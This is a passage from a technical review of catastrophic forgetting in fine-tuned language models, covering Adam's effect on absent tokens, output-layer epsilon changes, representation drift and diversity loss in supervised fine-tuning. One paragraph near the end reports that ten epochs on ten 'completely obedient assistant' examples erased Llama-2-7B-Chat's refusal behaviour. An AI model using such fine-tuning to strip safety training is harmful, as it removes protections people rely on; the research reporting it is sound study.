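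The effect is smaller in real training. Contexts vary, so some of the pushes cancel. The average v also includes older gradients, which were larger if the token's probability has since fallen, and this makes the steps smaller. With the default settings and no stored gradients at the start, the loss in the example would rise by about 3.4 nats in 1,000 steps, which is still a thirtyfold drop in probability.

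Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proves that in the idealised case of sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient, the bias of a token that never occurs falls by exactly η at every step. Kar also trained a small language model with 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred. Their typical probability ended at about one in 700,000 with ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, and at one in 2.7 billion with Adam at the default averaging time for v. The true rate of these tokens was zero, so Adam's lower figure isn't an error here. In fine-tuning, the same effect also lowers the probability of tokens that can occur but are missing from a small sample.

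Adam can also give too little probability to tokens that do occur, but rarely. When a rare token appears, its gradient is large, so v jumps and shrinks the upward step. During the long gap that follows, v decays and the downward steps grow. For a simplified version of Adam without m, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the approximate ratio of the token's final probability to its true frequency:

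κ / (2(exp(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the gap between appearances divided by the averaging time of v. If a token appears once every 200 steps and v averages over 20 steps, κ is 10 and the token ends up with about 3% of its proper probability. If v averages over 1,000 steps, κ is 0.2 and the token keeps 95%. In the small language model, where tokens appeared at random, the rarest ones typically got about 7% of their frequency with the short average and 94% with the long one. The balance between upward and downward pushes therefore holds under plain gradient descent but can fail under Adam.

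### Earlier work on rare-token embeddings

Researchers noticed the drift of rare tokens before they connected it with forgetting. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied models trained from scratch and found that most word embeddings ended up pointing in similar directions, within a narrow cone. They proved that if some direction has a negative inner product with every feature vector in the data, the best embedding for a word that never appears lies infinitely far along that direction. Training pushes the embeddings of very rare words in almost the same way, so they end up close together.

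Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested which part of the gradient causes the damage. They weakened the downward pushes that a rare token gets when another token is correct, and left its upward pushes unchanged. The loss on rare tokens fell by about 1.8 nats, while the loss on frequent tokens hardly changed. The model's generated text contained 345 different rare tokens, up from 91, compared with 300 in the comparable human text.

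Part of the drift comes from Adam. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to all the output embeddings sum to zero, so their average doesn't change. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this is no longer true under Adam, because rare tokens have a smaller v (the running average of squared gradients) and so take larger steps relative to their gradients. The paper's fix is to use the average v of all tokens for every embedding.

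However, a drift that all output embeddings share can be harmless, because adding the same vector to each one changes all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kar points out that such a shift has no effect on predictions if the model has separate input and output embeddings and training uses no weight decay.

### Which weights cause the forgetting

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park looked for the weights responsible for forgetting in pretrained models. In their main experiments, they trained models from four families on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without replay, and measured how much the loss rose on English and code.

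In the experiment, one group of weights was frozen at its pretrained values while the rest were trained, and the resulting forgetting was compared with that from ordinary training. The group's causal share is the percentage of forgetting that freezing it removes. This is stronger evidence that the group causes forgetting than a measurement of how far its weights moved, because weights can move a long way without causing any.

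They grouped weights by location (input embeddings, output embeddings, or the body of the network between them) and by the size of √v at the end of an ordinary run. The table shows the causal shares of the weights with the smallest √v (below 0.000001). The last column shows a control in which they froze as many body weights as output weights, again starting with those with the smallest √v.

| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Body | Body, equal number of weights |
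|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | −1.5% | −1.3% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% | −0.6% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% | (same table as output) | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The control matters because about three quarters or more of the output weights fall below this threshold, but only about 1% of the body weights do. Freezing the output weights didn't reduce what any of the five models learned about Korean.

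The body also plays a large part in forgetting. Freezing its weights with a √v between 0.00001 and 0.0001 removed 44% of the forgetting in Pythia-1.4B and 57% in TinyLlama, but also removed 24% and 14% of the learning, respectively. Causal shares needn't add up to 100%, because freezing one group of weights changes how the others train. The results therefore show that engineers can prevent a substantial part of the forgetting in the output embeddings with little or no loss of learning, but not that most forgetting happens there.

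A token may have a small √v even if it appears in the new text, so Han and colleagues also froze the output embeddings of all tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences there. This removed 38% to 71% of the forgetting in the same five models. Another method updated a token's embedding only on steps when the token appeared in the batch, which blocks most of the one-sided push. It removed 38% to 70% of the forgetting.

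The embeddings also moved as expected from the gradient. In three of the models trained on Korean, between 66% and 81% of the squared movement of absent tokens' embeddings was along a single direction, compared with 3% to 13% for common tokens. The rows of unobserved classes in image classifiers had also moved together.

These experiments report only the average loss on old text, so they don't show how much of the rise came from worse predictions of tokens absent from the new data and how much from worse predictions of other tokens.

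### Vocabulary deficiency

If missing tokens cause much of the forgetting, a corpus that lacks more of the old vocabulary should do more damage. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in the old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. An engineer can calculate it before training by counting tokens. For Pythia-410M, the results were:

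| New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Forgetting | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 nats | 0.00003 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 nats | 0.00003 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 nats | 0.0001 |

Korean caused eight times as much forgetting as code, partly because the Korean run used a higher learning rate. In a separate run at that rate, code caused 0.325 nats of forgetting, about half as much as Korean.

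The three corpora came out in the same order on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. This is modest support, since Korean text differs from mathematics in many ways besides its tokens. The measure also worked poorly across models. Over ten combinations of model and data, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold for success that Han and colleagues set in advance. It may help an engineer compare possible datasets for one model, but it can't predict how much that model will forget.

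### A larger epsilon for the output layer

*A Deafening Silence* addresses this by raising ε from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for the output layer only. When √v is much smaller than ε, Adam's step is approximately −(η/ε)·m. This is plain gradient descent with momentum, so the push again shrinks with the token's probability.

With the larger ε, a weight with a √v of 0.00000001, typical of the output layer, takes about one ten-thousandth of a full-sized step. A typical body weight has a √v of around 0.00001 and would take only 9% of a full-sized step, so the larger ε is used only for the output layer. The output-layer weights for common tokens have larger gradients, so they can still be trained.

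After training on Korean, the results were:

| Model | Forgetting, default ε | Forgetting, larger ε | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 nats | 0.373 nats | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 nats | 0.202 nats | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 nats | 0.187 nats | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 nats | 0.261 nats | 44.8% | +2.2% |
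| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 nats | 0.689 nats | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 nats | 0.044 nats | 60.2% | +0.8% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 nats | 0.035 nats | 65.3% | +1.1% |

An eighth model, Pythia-160M, broke down at the learning rate that its tuning procedure selected. Its forgetting was about 3.1 nats, and the larger ε increased it. At a tenth of that learning rate, the larger ε removed 73% of the forgetting. The method can't compensate for a learning rate that is much too high.

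The larger ε still reduced forgetting in longer runs. When Pythia-410M was trained on 400 million tokens of code, forgetting was 1.27 nats with the default ε, and the larger ε removed 56% of it. Adding replay reduced forgetting further. In Qwen, replaying 1% of old text removed 28% of the forgetting, the larger ε removed 70%, and the two together removed 80%.

### Comparison with penalties and low-rank adapters

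Han and colleagues compared the larger ε with other methods that need no old data, using Qwen and the Korean text:

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ε, output layer only | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| L2 penalty, weak | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| L2 penalty, medium | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| L2 penalty, strong | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| KL penalty, weakest tested | 96.5% | −95.3% |
| Very low learning rate | 98.8% | −53.8% |
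| Freezing the lowest six blocks of layers | −2.5% | −11.4% |
| LoRA | 12.0% | −27.1% |

The L2 penalty holds back useful changes along with harmful ones, so it removes much of the forgetting only when it is strong enough to limit learning. The KL penalty kept the model's old predictions on Korean text, which the training was meant to change. A weaker penalty might have balanced learning and forgetting better, but the comparison didn't include one.

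The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which text it is computed on. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty computed on old data preserved the old predictions while the model still fitted the new data. The poor result in Qwen is therefore evidence only against applying a strong KL penalty to the new text.

Han and colleagues tested the output layer's role more directly with LoRA, which usually leaves that layer frozen. With the layer frozen, Qwen's forgetting was 0.121 nats. When they trained the layer as well, at the same learning rate, forgetting rose to 2.820 nats, 23 times as much. The larger ε reduced it to 0.252 nats.

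Qwen uses one table for its input and output embeddings, so letting the output layer train also meant splitting that table in two, and the comparison could not separate the effects of the two changes. TinyLlama already has separate tables and showed the same pattern. Its forgetting rose from 0.062 to 1.018 nats when the output layer could train, and the larger ε reduced it to 0.077.

LoRA's protection comes from more than the frozen output layer. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. When TinyLlama was trained at that higher rate without LoRA but with its output layer frozen, it forgot 5.13 nats, so LoRA's small added matrices must also have limited the damage in the body. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise links LoRA's advantage to the frozen body. In its tests on small language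 models, freezing 86.5% or 93% of the weights led to nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, while LoRA caused much less.

### When the new data has no new vocabulary

The larger ε helps much less when the new text resembles the old. Han and colleagues compared two sets of instructions with answers, the English Alpaca and the Korean KoAlpaca. In three models, the larger ε removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting caused by KoAlpaca but only 6% to 15% of that caused by Alpaca. On Alpaca, freezing the feed-forward layers, a large part of the body, removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting but usually also reduced learning.

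Raising ε in the body instead removed 36% of the forgetting on Alpaca in Qwen with no clear downside. In Pythia-1.4B it removed 33% of the forgetting but also 7% of the learning. Old and new tasks share the body weights, so slowing updates to those weights can block new knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found a similar trade-off for facts. Freezing part of a model reduced forgetting only to the extent that it stopped the model from learning new facts, whichever part was frozen.

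The output-layer account also doesn't fully explain the results on KoAlpaca. Freezing attention, the layers that combine information from different positions in the text, removed 43% of the forgetting in Pythia-410M and 30% in Pythia-1.4B, with almost no loss of learning. The larger ε removed 30% and 33%, respectively. This isn't a fair comparison of locations, because the attention layers hold many more weights than a single band of the output layer. Han and colleagues leave open how much of the forgetting is due to attention itself.

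Freezing the entire output layer on KoAlpaca didn't reduce forgetting in either Pythia model. Han and colleagues suggest that a complete freeze stops the embeddings of common tokens from adjusting in ways that protect old abilities. A frozen output layer may also force harmful changes into the features, as results in image classifiers suggest. Neither explanation is certain, because a complete freeze worked as well as the larger ε in TinyLlama, trained on ordinary Korean text at its usual learning rate.

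Results also varied between runs. In six runs with Pythia-410M and Korean text that differed only in their random seeds, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 5% to 47%, and the change in learning ranged from −33% to +17%. The runs that reduced forgetting the least also tended to learn the least. A single training run may therefore give a result far from the average.

These datasets are small only compared with pretraining data. Forty million tokens is thousands of times more than the transcripts of a few hundred recordings contain. A smaller dataset lacks more of the vocabulary, which should increase the number of tokens whose probabilities are only pushed down, but it usually also means fewer training steps in which to push them down. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger, so they don't establish how much a larger ε would help on a really small dataset.

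### Why repair after training failed

Since the absent tokens' embeddings had moved mostly in one direction, reversing that movement might seem to be an easy repair. Han and colleagues subtracted various fractions of it from the trained embeddings. The best choice recovered 0.7% of the forgetting in OLMo, 2.5% in Qwen and 4.6% in Pythia-1.4B. Removing the whole shared movement hardly changed the forgetting and cost between 8% and 134% of the learning. (A loss above 100% means that the model predicted Korean worse than before training.)

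When they kept the shared movement and removed the rest, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. They conclude that the remaining movement compensates for the shared drift, so undoing one part of the change leaves the other parts mismatched. Consistent with this, completely resetting the embeddings of absent tokens increased forgetting by 69% in a Qwen model trained with 1% replay.

Moving every weight in the network part of the way back to its pretrained value worked much better. In the same Qwen set-up, this reversed 11% of the forgetting with a loss of 1% of the learning, and 81% with a loss of 30%. The old abilities were therefore largely recoverable, but not by correcting the output embeddings alone.

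In image classifiers, by contrast, Mai and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding the same constant to the score of every absent class. Some language models seem to lose accuracy in the same way. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained three small models to label the sentiment of sentences, then to label news topics. On the sentiment task, the part of the loss that comes from the total probability of the old answers rose in all 18 runs, while the part that comes from the choice between them fell in 16.

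In three runs of Pythia-410M where the two tasks used different answer words, accuracy on the old task, sentiment, fell to zero when the model could choose any token. When it could choose only between the two old answers, accuracy was 63%, 78% and 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a large enough constant to the logits of both old answers would restore accuracy to these levels even when the model could choose any token. The runs used Adam, so training with Adam doesn't by itself rule out this repair.

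Ruscio and colleagues also found that Adam's other average, m, contributes to the loss of old answers. They split each step into the part due to the current gradient and the part due to stored earlier gradients. In all 13 runs they analysed this way, the stored gradients tended on balance to lower the probability of the old answers, while the current gradient tended to raise it. A direct push on missing answers wouldn't by itself explain why the current gradient tends to raise their probability, so changes elsewhere in the network probably matter too.

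The failed repair and the successful one need not conflict. Han and colleagues changed the embeddings, which shifts each logit by an amount that depends on the context, whereas Mai and colleagues added the same constant to the logits for every image. Mai and colleagues also used a different optimiser, plain gradient descent with momentum, in their main experiments.

The tasks also differ, because the correct answer for an image of an absent class is always an absent class, while ordinary text mixes tokens that are absent from the new data with common ones. Raising the logits of all absent tokens therefore helps at positions where the correct token is one of them and hurts elsewhere. To compare the two cases directly, one could add one constant to the logits of all absent tokens in the models trained on Korean, choose its size on one sample of old text, and measure the loss on another sample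 of old text and on Korean text.

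## Fast loss of behaviour and slow loss of representations

Moving all of a language model's weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning restored much of what it had lost, so at least some of its old ability had survived. Whether such ability survives probably depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. Luo and colleagues tracked this over time in a network that had learned a grammar they generated, so they could check its knowledge exactly.

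### A grammar with known rules

The grammar builds sequences by replacing each symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols until only tokens are left. In a small version, the top symbol T becomes PQ or QP, P becomes "ab" or "cd", and Q becomes "ba" or "dc". T can then produce eight sequences, such as "abdc" and "cdba". Each pair comes from only one symbol, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the symbols.

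Deleting the rules that turn P into "cd" and Q into "ba" leaves only "abdc" and "dcab". All four letters still occur, but "d" never follows "c". A network fine-tuned on these two sequences should stop producing "cd". But when given "cd" as the start of a sequence, the network may still treat it as a P and continue correctly with "dc".

The missing outputs in this experiment are therefore missing only in certain contexts. The pretrained network assigns a high probability to a token after some prefix, but in the new data that token never follows that prefix, though it occurs elsewhere.

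The main experiment used 24 symbols at each level, six pairs per symbol and four levels of rules, which gives sequences of 16 tokens. Fine-tuning kept three of the six pairs for each symbol, reducing the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. The network was a transformer with 12.6 million parameters. It trained on newly generated sequences at every step, for a million steps before fine-tuning and up to 10 million during it.

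Luo and colleagues tracked how often the network generated deleted rules. They also tracked its loss on a kept continuation when the context before it was full of deleted rules, such as "dc" after "cd" in the small example.

Their third measure compares features. Take a sequence x and make a second version, Rx, by swapping one kept pair for a deleted pair that stands for the same symbol. The similarity is

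q = average of h(x) · h(Rx) / d

where h is the vector of d features, rescaled so that each feature has mean zero and variance one. If the network treats the two pairs as interchangeable, q is close to 1. If fine-tuning has separated them, q falls towards the value it has when the swapped-in pair stands for a different symbol.

### What disappeared first

The share of deleted rules in the generated sequences fell quickly from one half to near zero at every level of the grammar, starting at the bottom. q stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, at about the same time as the loss after deleted-rule contexts began to rise. For a long period, the network almost never produced a deleted rule but could still use one to predict what came next.

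Another test shows the same thing in generated text. Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it write the rest. After the fast suppression, the network usually wrote a second half that fitted the first and used only kept rules. Much later in training, the second half often no longer fitted, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

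Suppression took longer at higher levels of the grammar because deleting a higher rule changes the next-token probabilities less, which makes the gradient smaller. The time to suppress a rule at level ℓ grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of pairs kept per symbol. With k = 3, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

A simplified model with fixed features gives the same scaling for the first gradient step. Luo and colleagues also trained a linear approximation of the real network, but it matched the network's timing only at the lowest level and was too slow at higher levels. Changes inside the network must therefore speed up the suppression of higher rules, even while kept and deleted pairs remain interchangeable. It is not yet known why the simple scaling still holds at those levels.

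### A steady push and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues attribute the two losses to different causes. With Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps keep the same direction, but typically only about η√t if their directions are random, because most of the movement cancels. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second.

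With D = 0.01 and a learning rate of η = 0.0001, a steady push takes 100 steps and random movement takes 10,000. With a learning rate one tenth as large, they take 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps.

They fine-tuned the network at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against ηt, and those for q coincided when plotted against η²t. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew like √t. These results are consistent with a steady gradient that suppresses the deleted rules and random movement of the weights that slowly damages the features.

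Estimating each gradient on a small batch adds random noise to training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) found that this noise was enough to make the features of a two-layer network drift in a random walk.

The steady push might still have caused the slow damage, since it never fully stops. Luo and colleagues tested this by dropping a token from the loss once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, the point at which the token is about 3,000 times less likely than the top choice. With this change, the use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but q declined along the same curve as before.

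Continued suppression therefore does not cause the gradual loss of the features. The test is weaker evidence that noise causes it, because the modified loss still trains the network on the kept rules, and this training could also have a steady effect on the features. The dependence on η² supports the noise explanation more directly.

Two additions to the training changed the slow loss but not the fast one. An L2 penalty towards the pretrained weights delayed the damage to the features, or prevented it if the penalty was strong enough. Weight decay made the damage happen sooner if 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is the decay coefficient, was less than the time the noise took to cause it. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive a related effect for image classifiers. Late in training, the average features of an old class survive only in directions that the new classes don't use, and weight decay multiplies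 what survives by 1 − ηλ at every step.

The two scalings may also help explain why low learning rates reduce forgetting. Suppose learning a new task takes a fixed amount of steady movement, T = ηt. The accumulated random movement is then η√t = √(ηT). With a learning rate 100 times lower and 100 times as many steps, the steady movement is the same but the random movement is ten times smaller.

*Forgetting in Language Models* partly supports the noise explanation. Small models were trained on English, then on Spanish until they reached a fixed Spanish loss. They forgot less English at lower learning rates, but below a certain rate, lowering it further made training proportionally longer without reducing forgetting. Noise should keep shrinking as the rate falls, so the remaining forgetting must have had another cause.

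### French, Turkish and program code

Luo and colleagues repeated the main measurements on natural language. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. This is closer to the usual case of missing outputs, since English text contains few of the tokens typical of French.

The model stopped generating French long before step 100 (about 3.3 million tokens). One test of its features compared French sentences with copies in which all the words except the first and last were shuffled. A model that encodes what a sentence means should give the two versions different features. This model's features for the two versions became more alike only after about 100 steps. From then on, a French passage on the same subject gradually stopped helping the model predict the English sentence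 that followed it.

They then trained the model on both languages again, starting from different points in the English-only training. From step 100, performance on French returned almost at once to its original level. From step 1,000 or later, recovery took much longer, nearly as long as learning French took for a model trained only on English. The late-restart and English-only models both still learned French faster than a model with random weights, presumably because the two languages share much of their structure.

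The same order appeared when they fine-tuned on French alone, and in a model trained on English and Turkish. But the gap between losing the behaviour and losing the representations was much shorter than in the grammar, and they did not vary the learning rate. The experiment therefore supports the order of the losses but does not test whether noise caused the slow one. Weight decay is an unlikely cause, because at their settings it would need about 170,000 steps, and runs without it gave similar results.

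There is little evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files converted to a single style of indentation or text formatting. The other styles, such as indenting with tabs, remain valid Python. Luo and colleagues report a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases".

### Knowledge that comes back

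Earlier work showed that lost abilities can return. Kotha and colleagues (2024), cited in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), restored lost capabilities in language models with a different prompt.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used retraining instead. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

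To check whether the model still stored the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model could answer only from facts it had retained. Accuracy was still close to 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and 96% for the final one. They call such a loss spurious forgetting, and argue that the model has kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the task.

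Palit and colleagues show how missing answers can hide facts in this way. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. The network learned about both groups, then about new people whose answers all came from B's half, so A's answers were unobserved outputs during this second stage.

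Recall of A's facts collapsed before the network had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the network learned them, although A never appeared in training again, and then slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly for both groups, without a collapse.

During the collapse, the features of all of A's facts moved in a common direction that favoured B's half. Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in each output's logit over A's facts for each type of question. Subtracting this average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. This correction is more flexible than the single constant that Mai and colleagues added to the scores of absent image classes, but it requires the old facts.

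They attribute the partial recovery to normalisation, a step that rescales each feature vector to a standard length before the output layer. When the common shift is large, rescaling shrinks the part of the vector that identifies the individual fact. This helps at first, because for the new people that part still points to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, shrinking that part becomes harmful, so training reduces the shift, which also restores some of the old facts.

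The collapse also occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when the new facts had answers that the old ones never used. Recall of the old facts recovered after training on invented people but not after training on real products and their makers. A product's name is a clue to what kind of company makes it, so the common shift probably stayed useful. In both cases, removing the largest component of the change in each non-embedding weight matrix restored most of the lost recall but somewhat reduced recall of the new facts. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

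By contrast, Han and colleagues recovered less than 5% of the forgetting when they removed the shared movement of absent tokens' output embeddings. The common change may lie mainly in the body of the network. The tests also differ: Palit and colleagues measured recall of particular facts, whereas Han and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text.

The explanations of the slow loss also differ. Palit and colleagues describe a systematic effect of learning, in which each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles. Luo and colleagues' grammar had no new rules to learn, so noise could more easily dominate. The two processes could both occur when new data combines familiar and unfamiliar material.

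### The limits of probes and relearning

A linear probe is a new output layer trained on frozen features. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) measures forgetting in a network's features by the drop in a probe's accuracy after the network learns a new task.

A probe can score well above chance on a class the network never learned. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe on a network trained without one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes recognised 45.1% of that class's images, compared with 98.2% for the original network. Features learned for other classes evidently help, and the probe is trained on images of the missing class. Luo and colleagues avoided training the probe on deleted material by using only kept rules for training and testing it on deleted ones.

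Relearning speed has limits of its own. In the grammar experiment, the network took longer to start using deleted rules again the longer it had trained without them, even while probes still gave nearly perfect results. Further suppression had lowered the probabilities, and retraining had to raise them again. Rules at the lowest level even took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights. Slow relearning is therefore not proof that the features are gone. (This test used a single random seed.)

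Fast relearning can also be misleading, because a model may benefit from having seen the same names and question formats before. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) controlled for this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by teaching some invented facts correctly, showing others only as separate names and answers, and giving others a wrong answer.

After 100 steps of training on other facts, the model relearned the correctly taught facts faster than those whose names and answers it had seen only separately. Facts first taught with a wrong answer had no such advantage. By a rough conversion, earlier learning reduced the updates needed by about 18%. This is modest compared with the almost immediate return of French. The model had also only partly forgotten the facts before relearning them.

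### Evidence of early damage

Features can also change early in fine-tuning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with a billion parameters each. In the model they examined most closely, the main directions of the internal vectors rotated quickly in the first steps and more slowly afterwards. At the same training loss, higher learning rates led to more rotation and lower scores on general tests.

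This doesn't necessarily contradict Luo and colleagues. Their q compares the feature vectors of two inputs at the same point in training, so it stays near 1 if both vectors move together. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the features shifted clearly during early training on the new people, when brief retraining could still restore nearly all the old answers.

Image classifiers that learn new classes in sequence give stronger evidence of early disruption. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2022) found that the features of old classes shifted sharply within a few updates when new classes arrived, even with replay. Images of the new classes start with features close to those of old classes, and the loss pushes them apart. With few stored images, accuracy on the old classes did not recover. Leaving the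 old classes out of the loss on new images greatly reduced the disruption.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that losses are usually compared without accounting for how much the network had gained. Suppose a probe's accuracy on a task is 60% before the network trains on it, 70% afterwards and 61% after later tasks. The fall is only nine points, but it is 90% of the gain. When losses were measured as a share of the gain, networks that learned 19 small image tasks in sequence lost nearly as much in their features as in their outputs, except on the first few tasks. Even on those tasks, the surviving information was mostly of a kind that other tasks could also teach.

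Those networks started from random weights. Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no loss in the features of pretrained networks, a setting closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The objection still applies in part, because broad pretraining can produce features that separate a class well without detailed knowledge of it, so a probe may miss the loss of that detail.

A model with no spare capacity may have to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a model with only 6 million parameters that had trained on 100 billion tokens. The model could not reach a low loss on English and Spanish together, even with a penalty that protected its English predictions. Larger models, and models with less pretraining, forgot less.

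### Small datasets repeated over many epochs

Luo and colleagues generated new sequences at every step of the grammar experiment, so we can only infer that their results apply to a small dataset repeated over many epochs, or passes. For example, with the 765 recordings that Condado and Lobo used and an assumed batch size of 16, one epoch takes 48 steps and ten take 480. That could be enough for fast suppression but leaves little time for noise to accumulate. The lost outputs would then be mostly hidden, as they were in Mai and colleagues' image classifiers. But the bilingual model began to lose its French features after about 100 steps, so a short run does not guarantee that representations survive.

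Training for more epochs on a small dataset may not have the same effect as training on more new data. The grammar often allows several next tokens, so individual gradients never vanish. But a network that has memorised a small dataset can have a training loss close to zero. Under plain gradient descent, Prashant and colleagues' bound on the forgetting per step then also approaches zero, so the drift should slow. Adam divides its updates by the size of recent gradients, which could keep the weights moving for much longer.

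A small dataset may also limit which features change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows in a simplified linear model that fine-tuning changes features only in directions that the training inputs span. Repeating the same inputs adds no new directions. Features should therefore change little for inputs unlike the new data, but remain vulnerable to change for similar inputs such as "zh" and "sh". Neither Adam nor a deep network follows the linear theory exactly.

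Memorisation could weaken both of these protections. To fit individual examples, a network has to make changes specific to each one, and such changes caused the lasting erosion in Palit and colleagues' experiments. The harm might therefore be greatest while the network is memorising the data, and smaller in later epochs.

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that gave it the identity of a completely obedient assistant. Its safety score, based on how often it refused harmful requests, fell from 100% to zero. Training it for ten epochs on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. The original safety training may have still been intact, but refusing is a simple response that a model could perhaps learn afresh from ten examples. Training a model without safety training on the same ten refusals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

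## Valid answers the fine-tuning data does not show

Luo and colleagues deleted continuations from their grammar only in certain contexts, and the same tokens still occurred elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with answers, and this data has similar gaps. A prompt like "Suggest a drink for breakfast" has many good answers, but the data usually shows only one.

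Suppose a model gives "coffee", "tea", "juice" and "milk" a probability of 25% each, and the demonstrated answer is "tea". If training changes the logits directly with a step size of 1, the first step raises "tea" by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25. Repeating the step gives:

| Steps | "Tea" | Each other drink | Loss on "tea" | Average loss over the four drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats |
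| 1 | 47.5% | 17.5% | 0.74 nats | 1.49 nats |
| 10 | 92% | 2.6% | 0.08 nats | 2.75 nats |

The training loss almost disappears, while the model gets worse at predicting what people with different tastes would say.

Pretraining text also shows one continuation at a time, but it contains many similar contexts with different continuations. If four similar prompts each showed a different drink, their effects on the drinks' probabilities would roughly cancel until the model learned to tell the prompts apart and memorised an answer for each. A small dataset has fewer such examples, and repeating it for several epochs makes memorisation more likely. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) also consider this property of cross-entropy more harmful in SFT than in pretraining.

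In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the probabilities of whole answers while fine-tuning models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, each with one preferred answer. Every 25 updates, they scored other possible answers to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the demonstrated answer became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. The demonstrated answer with its words in random order became less likely from the start.

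As in the experiment with handwritten digits, raising the probability of one answer also raises that of similar ones. This effect weakens as the model learns the demonstrated answer, until competition for probability outweighs it and the similar answers become less likely. Answers to other training questions kept gaining probability, which may be why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from another.

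### How much generation narrows

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) measured the variety of text generated by six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, using LoRA on compressed weights, and sampled several answers to each test prompt. Their main measure, Self-BLEU, scores from 0 to 100 how much the words and phrases of each answer overlap with those of the others. Another language model graded the quality of the answers from 0 to 5.

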